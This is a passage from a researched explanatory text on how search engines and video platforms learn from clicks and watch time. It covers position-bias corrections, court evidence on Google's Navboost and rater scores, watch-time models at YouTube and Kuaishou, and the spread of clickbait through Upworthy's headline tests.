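| From the whole list at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
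| From pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Random ordering scored 6.69. The training method mattered much more than the correction, which helped slightly in some cases and hurt in others. When the researchers trained language models from scratch, corrections had larger effects but did not consistently help. One raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best of these language models scored 8.48 and used no correction.

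BM25, a decades-old formula that scores pages mainly by how well their words match the query, reached 9.54. It beat every model trained on clicks, including models that had the BM25 score as an input.

Position bias on Baidu was strong, and the corrected models predicted clicks better, but they didn't produce rankings that experts liked more. Hager and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The click data covers only the ten results that users saw, while the graded pages came from the top thousand candidates and probably included much worse ones. Baidu's ranking was already good, which left less room for improvement. Biases other than position may also have affected users' clicks. A lack of identifiability seems a less likely explanation, since the different estimates of position bias agreed.

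Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) try to deal with several biases at once in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*. They measure how much information about the biases leaks into a model's relevance scores, and penalize the leakage during training. They report better rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position and trust bias interact. It is still unclear whether the method would close the gap on Baidu, where better click prediction did not mean better expert grades.

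The last reason Hager and colleagues give is that users and experts may want different pages. This could help reconcile the Baidu results with the success on the scientific search engine, where interleaving compared rankings by users' clicks. If a correction makes a model better at predicting clicks, a comparison based on clicks will show the improvement, but expert judgments may not.

### What people would click if they saw everything

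Chapelle and Zhang had already found that the preferences from their click model contradicted the editors' on 20% of pairs. Sometimes the users' choice was reasonable. For "bank of america", editors favored the bank's homepage, while most users clicked the online banking page. In other cases, the excerpt on the results page described the page poorly. People searching for travel insurance tended to click well-known insurers, even when a smaller company specialized in what they were looking for.

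Removing position bias doesn't remove these differences. With the right examination probabilities, the correction recovers how often people would click each result if they looked at all of them, but not whether they would be glad they clicked. If result B in the earlier example gets its clicks because of a misleading title, 0.40 is still the correct estimate of its appeal, and a ranking trained on that estimate will move B from third place to first, where four times as many people will see the title.

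## Court records and leaked documents on clicks in Google search

In October 2020, the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for illegally protecting a monopoly in search. The case depended partly on whether rivals could match Google's results without click data on Google's scale, so both sides had to explain in court how Google uses clicks. The 2023 trial and the 2025 proceedings over remedies made public a lot of testimony and internal material that Google had kept confidential.

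The strongest evidence on how the system works is the sworn testimony of Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search. Google called him as its own witness, so he had some reason to play down the role of clicks, but the government's lawyer questioned him using Google's documents. The internal slides are more candid because Google employees wrote them for colleagues. But the employees also simplified, sometimes to win an argument inside the company, and the published versions omit many pages and figures. Judge Amit Mehta heard both sides before making his findings, but he was ruling on competition, not on whether clicks improve results. Notes of two calls with Google engineers in 2025 are weaker evidence, since neither engineer was under oath and Google's outside lawyers were on the calls.

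### Navboost

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak described how Google search narrows down pages in stages. Google's index lists, for every word, the pages that contain it. For a query of several words, the search engine finds the pages that appear on all the lists, starting with those likely to be good, and stops when it has tens of thousands. It then scores these pages using a collection of signals. Machine learning models adjust the scores of the top several hundred.

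Navboost, one of the signals in the middle step, dates from about 2005, possibly earlier. It stores which results users clicked for each query over the past 13 months. In a later call, recorded in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak described it as a lookup table of counts that links queries to documents.

Until 2017 the table covered 18 months of clicks. Google shortened the period to 13 months after several kinds of experiments, including interleaving. Nayak did not consider the change especially important. The oldest five months of clicks were probably adding little overall, although he pointed out that old clicks are sometimes more useful than new ones, as with turkey recipes.

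Google also splits click data by location and device, because the same words can mean different things. In a 2014 newsletter for search staff, Google employees gave the example of "Norton Pub". People on desktop computers meant the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub called Norton. Separating the phone data didn't fully solve the problem, because two of the three most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which wouldn't help someone in California.

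Splitting clicks into more groups leaves fewer in each. If a query gets 1,200 clicks in 13 months and Google divides them among 50 states and two kinds of device, the average group has 12. This is one reason a search company with a great deal of data might still want more.

Nayak repeatedly corrected the government's lawyer for suggesting that Navboost picks the several hundred pages. He said Navboost is a factor, but many pages have no clicks, and Google also scores pages on how well they match the topic, how other pages link to them and where the user is. Navboost can help a page only after the search engine has retrieved it and users have had a chance to click it, so Google needs some other way to first find the page for a new pub in Rochester, for example. The statistical corrections for position bias have the same limitation.

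A companion system called Glue does the same for maps, images and everything else on the results page that isn't an ordinary web link. It counts hovers, scrolls and swipes as well as clicks. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) quotes internal documents about a faster version, Instant Glue, which uses only the last 24 hours of data, with a delay of about ten minutes. Google's staff gave the example of a search for "nice pictures" on the day of an attack in Nice, France. Most people searching for that phrase would then want news, and Instant Glue would remove the usual box of attractive images.

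### Lehman's plan to predict clicks and patch the faults

In *Unified Click Prediction* (2016), a set of slides for his colleagues, Google ranking engineer Eric Lehman wrote that the company had relied more and more on clicks over the previous decade, despite worries that established pages would keep their places and new ones would go undiscovered. He said that showing people what they want to click was not the ultimate goal. A ranking built only for that would promote clickbait, pornography and appealing pages that don't answer the query, and it would demote official pages.

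But he considered it close to the goal, and Google could do it extremely well because it had trillions of examples of user behavior. So he proposed that Google predict which results users will click, boost those results, and then patch the problems with quality and relevance. In his speaker notes, he described this approach as "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." He said Google had been doing this for years.

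Lehman wanted to predict what users would click "given a fair opportunity". This is almost exactly what position-bias corrections are designed to estimate. Several Google teams had been working toward the same goal with very different methods, and he wanted to unify their work.

Under Lehman's proposal, the teams predicting clicks would train their models on past behavior and test them on what users did next. About a billion new examples arrived each day, so the teams could measure even small improvements in small countries. The test would also favor models that kept up with new events, since the queries would always be fresh. Lehman acknowledged that this left the harder job of balancing different measures of quality to someone else, later in the process.

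That division of labor is the weak point of the plan. A model scores better on the test if it predicts clicks on lurid headlines, so someone has to notice that fault from evidence other than clicks and write a patch for it. The plan therefore depends on having such evidence and on the faults being few enough to patch.

Lehman's main argument for clicks was their level of detail. Google had about a million human ratings of search results, which he thought more than enough to tune its ranking formulas. It also had about 100 billion clicks, or 100,000 for every rating. In his example, clicks showed that pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". The standard set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million.

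Lehman claimed more broadly in another internal presentation that Google barely understands documents, so it watches how people react to them and memorizes the reactions. He called this "fake" understanding and said that it fails when a page is new, recently changed or rarely shown. He also thought that a search page should be designed so that Google can learn from what users do on it, since each user's reactions improve the results for the next user.

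### Turning behavior into judgments

Counting or predicting clicks doesn't establish what a click means. Google's *Logging & Ranking*, slides for a talk to the staff who maintain the company's logs, explains that the logs contain no explicit judgments about which results were good. Google has to infer those from clicks, swipes, scrolls and pauses. Engineers start with a small amount of "ground truth", such as human ratings, and look at what users do when shown a result known to be good or bad. They then look for the same patterns in the rest of the logs. By the time of the talk, people had worked on this fairly steadily for more than 15 years, and the patterns were still only statistical.

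The presenter asked the audience which result is bad if someone clicks three. The answer was that all three probably are, because someone who needs three clicks is probably having trouble finding an answer. Engineers then have to work out which of the three was most promising. Joachims' early rule also compared results only with each other.

Google also found position bias in its own data. Nayak said in the 2025 call that an early signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. In a search for "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it would still get more clicks and keep its place. A Google engineer modified the signal to account for position.

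The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) reports that Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost, said Google's basic click signal had historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. A misleading title can increase clicks more easily than it can increase the time readers spend on the page.

According to Kim, engineers built almost all of Google's signals by hand. They look at the data, choose the shape of the curve that turns a raw measurement into a score, and set its thresholds. If something goes wrong, they know which part to fix, so patching is easier than it would be in one large model trained to predict clicks.

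*Logging & Ranking* calls learning from logs "the main mechanism behind ranking", which sounds stronger than Nayak's description of Navboost as one factor among many. The two are compatible, since clicks also feed other parts of the system. But the presenter said the talk was a sales pitch to persuade the logging team to give more attention to the ranking team's needs, so the claim may be exaggerated.

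### What Google said in public, and the 2024 leak

Google had long been guarded about clicks. *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 Google presentation, told employees working on search to discuss clicks only with people who needed to know and understood that the topic was confidential. "Google has a public position. It is debatable," the presenter wrote, and asked employees not to invent their own. One reason for the secrecy was that outsiders constantly try to manipulate search results, and anyone who knows that clicks matter can try to supply fake ones. The presenter also warned that lawsuits were frequent and that staff emails would probably end up in them.

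Nayak gave a version of the public position in the 2025 call, saying that Google avoids "simply" predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. This is hard to reconcile with Lehman's statement that Google had been predicting clicks and boosting the results for years, unless "simply" means that Google doesn't rely on click predictions alone. Lehman never proposed using click predictions without patches either.

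Internal documents listing attributes used in Google's ranking leaked in 2024, but they are weaker evidence than the court record. Kim said the documents named certain components but did not include the curves or thresholds. Without these, a reader can learn that Google records a measurement but not whether a large value raises a page by one place or by fifty. Google may also no longer use a listed attribute. The trial testimony is better evidence on both points, because Nayak confirmed under oath that Navboost was in use and described where it fits in ranking.

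### The human raters

Google's main check on clicks is a score called IS, which it calculates from the judgments of about 16,000 human raters around the world. Nayak agreed at trial that IS is the company's primary top-level measure of search quality.

Suppose an engineer wants to test an idea for improving the ranking. Google already has a set of, say, 15,000 queries whose results raters have judged, and the engineer runs these queries through the modified system. Most of the results are the same pages in a different order, so raters need to judge only the new pages. The engineer then compares the new IS score with the old one. A chart at trial put the number of these experiments at 616,386, far more than the number of slower tests in which raters compare two complete pages side by side.

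Raters have weaknesses that users don't. The government's lawyer gave the example of a user who wants to hang a 500-pound picture and has done it before. That user can tell good advice from bad, but a rater may not be able to. Google staff had noted that raters get a few minutes to grasp a topic that users may have known for years. In documents that Oard quoted, they added that raters may misunderstand technical queries and undervalue fresh results.

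Nayak replied that raters are supposed to stand in for a typical user, who has probably never hung a 500-pound picture. He also testified that when IS goes up, people use Google search more. This is evidence that IS measures something real, but how much people search is itself a behavioral measure, and the correlation holds only for users as a whole.

Google trains its three main deep learning models on both clicks and human ratings. It trains RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages, first on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes it on ratings. It trains RankEmbed BERT, which can also retrieve pages, in the same order. The third model, DeepRank, uses the language model BERT to estimate how well a page fits the query. Ratings even influence Navboost, because Google chooses some of its settings to maximize IS.

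### "Teaching to the test"

This use of ratings became an issue at trial because Google relied on IS to argue that its lead did not come from having more clicks. Its expert, Edward Fox, studied what happened when Google retrained six ranking components with less user data. The retrained version and a comparable Google system differed by 0.113 in IS, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true difference could have been zero. The difference between Google and Bing was 3.924. On these figures, the extra user data explained about 3% of Google's lead.

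Nayak had testified that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point. If the scales are the same, Google's lead over Bing was nearly eight times that drop, and the retraining lowered IS by less than a quarter of it.

Oard, the plaintiffs' expert, called part of Google's lead over Bing "teaching to the test". Because Google tunes its components to IS ratings and Bing does not, Google would score well on IS even if its results were no more useful than Bing's. Google also had raters judge the mobile version of results, although by its own assessment Bing was comparable on desktop. When Google collected Bing's results for comparison, Bing sometimes didn't have the user's location.

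Asked about the mobile ratings, Fox said that Google had decided years earlier to run its rater experiments that way. He did not know what accounted for the other 97% of the gap, but he was confident that it wasn't user data. Nayak's testimony that users search more when IS rises is the better answer to the charge of teaching to the test, since a score that no longer tracked quality should not predict what users do. But his testimony doesn't show that a point of IS means the same thing for Google, which trains on IS, as for Bing, which doesn't.

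The charge makes little difference to Fox's 3%. Even if half of the measured gap with Bing were an artifact, the effect of user data would still be only about 6% of the rest. Oard's stronger objection was that the experiment left out many of the ways Google uses clicks. The six components were chosen for their effect on ordinary web links, and Fox never said that Glue was among them. The score covered the top five items on the page, including maps and answer boxes, and the first item carried about 44% of the weight. If a map came first, retraining the web ranking could not affect that part of the score.

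The experiment also held the rest of the system fixed. It could not show how much Google's engineers learn from logs when looking for new ideas, or how much fresh clicks help on the day of a major news event. Oard reported a larger effect on rare queries, but the published slides omit the numbers. Fox's result is decent evidence that retraining a few mature components on fewer clicks lowers common measures of quality only slightly, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that never had those clicks.

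### Whether language models need fewer clicks

Lehman once called learning from users the key to truly understanding language, but he came to believe that language models reduce the need for user data. If Google can use a model to interpret a page from its text, it has less reason to track how people react to the page.

The other evidence supports him in part. Google's staff explained in a newsletter that understanding language takes a lot of computation but only a modest amount of data, while knowledge of the world takes as much data as possible. DeepRank could learn the language and common sense that raters use to guess whether a page is relevant, but it lacked the capacity to learn everything that shapes users' preferences. Nayak said at trial that newer language models get much of their knowledge of the world from text on the web rather than search logs.

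Google has also been training on shorter periods. Nayak mentioned 90 and 60 days in the 2025 call, and said that RankEmbed had learned from a sample of a single month. Google was by then arguing against sharing its data, so it had an interest in saying that rivals could manage with less. But in 2023 he had testified that all three deep learning models used clicks and that ratings alone were not enough to train RankBrain. He also agreed that BERT had not replaced systems that memorize clicks, such as Navboost. Language models seem to have reduced the number of clicks Google needs for some jobs without removing the need for them.

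### The ruling and the data-sharing remedy

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he summarized his finding that the deals kept rivals from collecting the queries and related data they needed to compete, while Google collected an unparalleled amount. Passages quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) show that he saw a cycle in which more user data improves the results, better results attract more users, and the added revenue pays for more default deals.

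In the same passages, Mehta equated the 13 months of data behind Navboost with more than 17 years of Bing's. Oard's slide, based on 2020 market figures, gave more than 13 years. By either estimate, Google was collecting at least 12 times as much data per month as Bing. Neither figure measures how much the data improves the results.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with "qualified competitors". The order excludes advertising data but includes the records behind Glue, which pair queries and results with clicks, hovers and other behavior. Google may charge the marginal cost of providing the data, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v Google Search Case*. The order runs for six years, but Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause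 search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the data as a one-time snapshot. A snapshot could help a rival learn patterns like "dvm", but it would soon be useless for searches about the day's news. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that Mehta had narrowed the data-sharing provisions so much that they might not work.

Both sides have appealed. Google says it won its position fairly, while the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling and stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the data-sharing order for now, because sharing was still months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and Google can then ask again for a pause. The appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*,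 2026).

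## Engineering papers on watch time in video recommendation

A search engine can only estimate what users thought of a page from how soon they return to the results. A video site has more information because the video plays on the site, which can log when the viewer leaves. In 2012, Google's YouTube rebuilt its ranking around that information.

### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. In an August 2012 blog post, YouTube explained that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if people soon stopped watching. In March 2012, it began suggesting videos that would increase the viewer's total time on YouTube, including time spent on later videos. It made the same change to search results later that year and announced it in a second post.

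Cristos Goodrow, an employee who had worked on Google's product search, emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose that, all else being equal, the goal should be watch time. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email as it appears in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

Both YouTube posts summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching". The August post said that watch time across the site had risen immediately but didn't say how far clicks had fallen. Goodrow later told Business Insider that YouTube still got plenty of views but no longer tried to maximize them. As of that interview, YouTube's last published count was 4 billion views a day, in 2012.

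YouTube argued that longer viewing meant happier viewers, more engaged audiences for creators and more revenue for its partners. It inferred the claim about happier viewers from behavior, and neither post supported that claim with anything viewers had said.

Watch time soon became a company-wide target. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* reports that YouTube's leaders decided in the fall of 2012 to aim for a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. The August post had put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. MediaPost reports that YouTube was a third of the way to the goal by 2014, when Susan Wojcicki became its chief executive. She supported the goal because she thought such a clear, measurable target would energize people. YouTube's *You know what's cool?*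 (2017) announced that the company had reached it in 2016, and repeated that time was a better guide than views to whether people enjoyed a video.

### Predicting seconds with a model built for clicks

To rank videos by watch time, a recommender system has to predict how long each viewer will watch each candidate. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) did this by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Logistic regression learns the odds of an outcome, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

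The training method changes how much each example counts. An example counts in proportion to the seconds watched if the viewer clicked the video, and once if they didn't.

Suppose YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. In the simplest case, the model gives every showing the same probability q. Training then chooses the q that maximizes

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) × log q + (N − k) × log(1 − q)

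At the maximum, the derivative is zero, so (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / q = (N − k) / (1 − q). Rearranging gives the learned odds:

q / (1 − q) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom by N. The top becomes the average watch time per showing, E[T], where a showing without a click counts as zero seconds. The bottom becomes 1 − p, where p is the click-through rate:

odds = E[T] / (1 − p)

When clicks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time in seconds. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts YouTube's click-through rate at about 1%. At that rate, the odds would be about 1% higher than the expected watch time.

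Here is how two videos might compare over 1,000 showings each:

| Video | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | Seconds watched per showing | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 3 | 3.3 |
| B | 40 | 300 | 12 | 12.5 |

A gets two and a half times as many clicks as B, but each showing of B produces four times as much viewing as each showing of A, so ranking by clicks puts A first and ranking by watch time puts B first.

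The approximation becomes inaccurate when clicks are common. In a simulation with a 50% click rate, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* found odds of 12.6 when the true average was 6.3. An error that large can also put videos in the wrong order. Suppose half of viewers click a video and watch for 10 seconds, while 5% click another and watch for 160 seconds. The second video has the higher true average (8 seconds versus 5) but the lower odds (8.4 versus 10).

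### Duration bias

Ranking by watch time creates a new distortion because an abandoned long video can score higher than a short one watched to the end. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after three minutes has watched 180 seconds, while someone who finishes a two-minute video has watched 120 and couldn't have watched more without replaying it.

YouTube's stated goal of increasing total viewing would reduce this problem if people who finished a short video went on to another. But the 2016 formula counts only the time spent on the recommended video. YouTube had warned creators that longer videos wouldn't necessarily get more watch time, because it's harder to hold viewers' attention longer. That may discourage padding, but a long video that loses its audience slowly still has an advantage.

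Zhan and colleagues studied this bias at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In more than 20 billion records, people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, the app shifted toward showing longer videos. The researchers attribute the shift to Kuaishou's goal of increasing watch time. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and creators may also have started making longer videos.

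The paper separates two effects of a video's length. A longer video gives people more to watch, and a model that predicts watch time should take that into account. But the system also shows long videos more often, so they supply more of the training data. Under YouTube's weighting, long viewings also count for more in training, so the model learns less about short ones.

The correction sorts the training data by video length into groups of equal size. Within each group, it replaces each watch time with a percentile, which compares that viewing with others of similarly long videos. Kuaishou then trains one model to predict percentiles for all the groups. For a new viewer and video, the system converts the predicted percentile into the watch time at that percentile in the video's group.

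In a hypothetical example, 120 seconds of watch time might be at the 90th percentile for two-minute videos, and 180 seconds at the 60th percentile for ten-minute videos. During training, the finished short video now counts as the stronger result. But if the model predicts those same percentiles for a new viewer, the system converts them back to 120 and 180 seconds and ranks the long video first. The correction improves the estimate of watch time, but the ranking still favors videos with longer predicted watch times.

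Zhan and colleagues compared the methods on about 1.3 billion viewing records, measuring how often each model put pairs of viewings in the right order. A model that predicted watch time directly got 68.4% of pairs right, and an adaptation of YouTube's method got 69.4%. The percentile model reached 71.5% with 30 length groups. It reached 70.8% with a single group, and so no separation by length, which means most of the gain came from predicting percentiles. Separating by length had a larger effect on the average error, cutting it from 36.5 to 26.5. The average error for direct prediction was 28.2. Using many more groups made the results worse because each group had less data.

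In a 24-hour live test, each method ran for 5% of Kuaishou's users, or more than 15 million people. An extended version of the percentile model increased total watch time by 0.746% over direct prediction, compared with 0.184% for the adapted YouTube method. A typical improvement to Kuaishou's algorithms adds about 0.1%, according to the paper. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not reliably change. Kuaishou adopted the method. The live results don't include the lengths of the videos people saw, so it is unclear whether the shift toward long videos slowed.

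### Ranking for several goals

Video sites can also limit the effect of watch time by combining it with other predictions. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that scores a few hundred candidates while someone is watching a video. It predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and what the paper calls satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system multiplies these predictions, with a weight for each. Engineers set the weights by hand, so they still have to decide how much viewing time to trade for a better rating.

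The predictions normally share most of one neural network. This saves computation, but it can make the predictions worse when the behaviors have little in common. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the shared network with several smaller networks, called experts, with each prediction using its own learned mix of them.

In live tests, the version with eight experts increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and viewers' survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a small shared network. A larger shared network, which needed as much computation as the eight experts, increased time spent by 0.1% and ratings by 1.89%. The larger network thus achieved more than half of the improvement in ratings without using experts.

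The system also corrects for position, using an early form of the two-tower models that Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke later analyzed. A small network, which the paper calls a shallow tower, handles position and device type. YouTube wanted a correction that could keep learning as behavior and popularity changed daily, and that didn't require random experiments beforehand to measure attention.

The shallow tower increased the engagement metric by 0.24% in a live test. Giving the main network the position as an ordinary input changed the metric by −0.07%, and training the network to ignore position changed it by 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also show that the learned effect of position gets smaller further down the list. This is weaker evidence than the live gain that the tower isolated position bias, because the better videos were also near the top. However, the paper reports only engagement for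 the live test, not survey ratings.

### Watch-time models in 2025 and 2026

In *DADF*, Kuaishou engineers Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) started with a watch-time model whose predictions were about right on average. When it predicted 30 seconds, for example, people watched for about 30 seconds. But it overestimated viewings that turned out short and underestimated those that turned out long, even among videos of similar length.

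Some error in predicting watch time is unavoidable. If a viewer is equally likely to watch a video for 10 seconds or 50, the best single prediction is 30, which will always be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues tried to correct only the part of the error that they could predict from other information. They left the existing model unchanged and trained a second one to multiply its output by a correction factor. The second model uses the viewer and video data available before the video plays, along with the system's predictions of other behavior. It treats videos of different lengths separately because the prediction errors follow different patterns.

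The correction reduced the average error by 4.33% in tests with seven original models on two public datasets. It helped some models much more than others. For Zhan and colleagues' percentile method, the error on one dataset fell only from 4.123 to 4.106.

Kuaishou then tested the correction in three parts of its live system for seven days each. Average time per device rose by 0.649% in the main ranking step, 0.235% in a faster preliminary ranking step and 0.199% in a reduced version of the service. In the main ranking test, the share of views that reached the end rose by 0.467%, and the share lasting three seconds or less fell by 0.477%. The company adopted the correction in all three parts.

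The streaming service Tubi replaced a weighted click model with Tweedie regression, which predicts watch time directly, according to *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, a summary of Tubi's paper by the software vendor Shaped. Tweedie regression suits data with many zeros and a few very large values, which is typical when most people ignore a suggestion and a few watch a whole film. Watch time rose by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, while a simpler measure of conversions fell slightly. Like YouTube in 2012, Tubi accepted a weaker immediate response in return for longer viewing.

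Other researchers have tried to estimate interest separately from video length. A 2024 method by Haiyuan Zhao and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, estimates how long someone would have kept watching if the video hadn't ended. If a viewer finishes a two-minute video, the method treats their interest as lasting at least two minutes, so that video could rank above a ten-minute video they left after three. This addresses the original distortion more directly than predicting watch time more accurately does.

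### More viewing and better viewing

The live tests are good evidence that these methods increase viewing, since at this scale even a change of a few tenths of a percent is unlikely to be luck. Outsiders can check some of the offline comparisons because they use public datasets, but only the companies can repeat the live tests. Companies have more reason to publish methods they adopted than ones that failed, so the published gains are probably larger than those of a typical attempt.

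Watch time is both what the models predict and the main measure of their success. Zhan and colleagues explain that a more accurate model should increase total viewing because it puts the videos people will watch longest at the top. This would be true even if people regretted watching them. For someone who watches an hour a day, a 0.746% gain in watch time is about 27 extra seconds, which might come from better suggestions or from suggestions that make it harder to stop.

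The drop in very short viewings at Kuaishou fits both explanations, since people may have had fewer videos to skip or may have found the videos harder to leave. Of these tests, only the YouTube comparison of network designs included viewers' ratings, which rose along with viewing time. That suggests the two goals can improve together, at least when a change makes the predictions more accurate.

In 2019 the Los Angeles Times reported that YouTube was working on a metric called "quality watch time", partly to make up for earlier failures to limit toxic content. The company had not yet decided how the metric would work.

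## Clickbait and the platforms' countermeasures

A new ranking also changes what people make. Publishers and video makers can see which of their posts bring traffic, and they produce more posts like those. When the ranking is based on clicks, some respond by writing better articles. Others use tricks that raise clicks without improving the article, which is known as producer-side gaming. Corrections for position bias don't prevent this gaming because they only change the order of existing items.

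Clickbait is the best-known example. A traditional headline tells readers enough to decide whether to read the article. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) contrasts the Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt" with a headline from the American website Upworthy about a librarian who refused to lend a boy books because of his skin color. The Upworthy headline ended "That Backfired For Her", so readers had to click to find out how.

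### From headline tests to imitation

Upworthy, which started in 2012, is the best-documented case of how such headlines spread. Its editors had to draft at least 25 headlines for each story, according to Nieman Lab. They tested a few of them on Upworthy's site, which showed each visitor one version at random. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how editors watched the views and clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner.

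The winning headline then went out on Facebook, whose feed at the time favored posts that got many clicks. More people saw it, which brought more clicks. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. Other publishers copied the style. Nickl and colleagues point out that such a style can spread without anyone understanding why a headline works, since successful headlines are the ones other writers see and imitate. In March 2015 one of Upworthy's founders said, "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

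The individual tests were weak, so many headlines must have won partly by luck. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on automating such experiments, reports that the average test compared 4.64 versions, each with about 3,569 views and 54 clicks. A version expected to get 54 clicks could easily get 40 or 68 by chance. An editor could spot a headline that doubled the clicks, but not one that raised them by a tenth. The dashboard's "significance" score didn't help much, because it compared a headline with earlier ones on the same pages instead of with its rivals in the test.

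### What the tests show about wording

Random variation averages out over thousands of tests, so researchers can use the archive to answer questions that Upworthy's editors could not. Matias and colleagues published 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran from January 2013 to April 2015. They first released a small sample so that researchers could form hypotheses, then released the rest only to teams that had committed to an analysis plan.

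Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) received 22,743 of the tests under this arrangement for *Negativity drives online news consumption*. After dropping those that did not vary the headline, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and compared headlines for the same story. In an average-length headline of about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one extra negative word raises clicks per 10,000 views from 139 to about 142.

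Upworthy would have needed roughly 15,000 clicks per version, instead of 54, to detect an effect that small in a single test. Still, the finding is solid. *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023) merges the work of two teams that had independently submitted almost identical results in the same week. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) also found, using 24,333 pairs of headlines, that negative words helped, but could not confirm that positive words hurt. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines from the archive and found that words about group identity add to the effect.

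This kind of wording explains little about which headline gets more clicks. Gligorić and colleagues' model, which used emotion, length, pronouns and a few other features, picked the headline with more clicks 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for the pairs with the largest gaps in clicks, it reached only 58%. Banerjee and Urminsky report in *The Language That Drives Engagement* that earlier research and industry advice often identified features that mattered but didn't reliably predict whether they would help or hurt.

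Upworthy objected to the negativity finding, saying that the data were old, the changes in clicks were modest, and a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. The last point has some force, because in one of Robertson and colleagues' examples the dictionary counted a swear word in a cheerful headline about marijuana as negative. Editors also changed several things at once when they rewrote a headline, so something other than the negative words may explain the difference in clicks. The data contain only clicks, not readers' opinions of the articles.

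After publication, a researcher noticed a more serious problem: some versions had received unexpectedly unequal numbers of views. Matias (2024) traced this to 22% of the tests, all between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a server cache that showed everyone the same version of a page until the stored copy expired. Different headlines would then have been shown at different times of day, to different readers. The teams that had published causal findings from the archive reran their analyses without these tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

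In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) also left out the suspect tests and examined whether a result from one month holds in another. They sorted headlines by meaning into 50 groups. A group's click-through rate typically moved by about 15% of its average from one month to the next. They then used other tests to predict how two comparisons from early 2014 would come out in later months. For one comparison, the predictions from their more flexible method closely tracked the actual results, with a correlation of 0.97. For the other, the correlation was −0.87, so the predictions tended to move in the opposite direction to the results.

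A publisher therefore can't learn a formula once and stop testing. Chartbeat, which sells headline testing, claims in *Does headline testing lose value over time?* that some websites run more than 1,000 tests a week.

Upworthy's headline style seems to have become less effective over time. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines got fewer clicks the later they appeared. A headline one standard deviation later in the archive had about 27% lower odds of a click, while a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new, which is plausible, but Upworthy also changed its page layout and audience during the two years the archive covers.

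### Facebook's measures, 2014 to 2017

Facebook's first measure against clickbait, in August 2014, used how long people stayed away after clicking a link, much as Google's click signal did. Facebook showed a link to fewer people if readers tended to open it and come straight back. It also compared a link's clicks with its likes, comments and shares, and ranked links lower if many people opened them but few discussed or shared them.

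Publishers can get around both signals. They can keep readers on the page by spreading an article over a slideshow or putting the promised answer at the bottom, and they can ask readers for likes and comments. The second signal was also poorly suited to catching Upworthy, because people shared its articles in enormous numbers.

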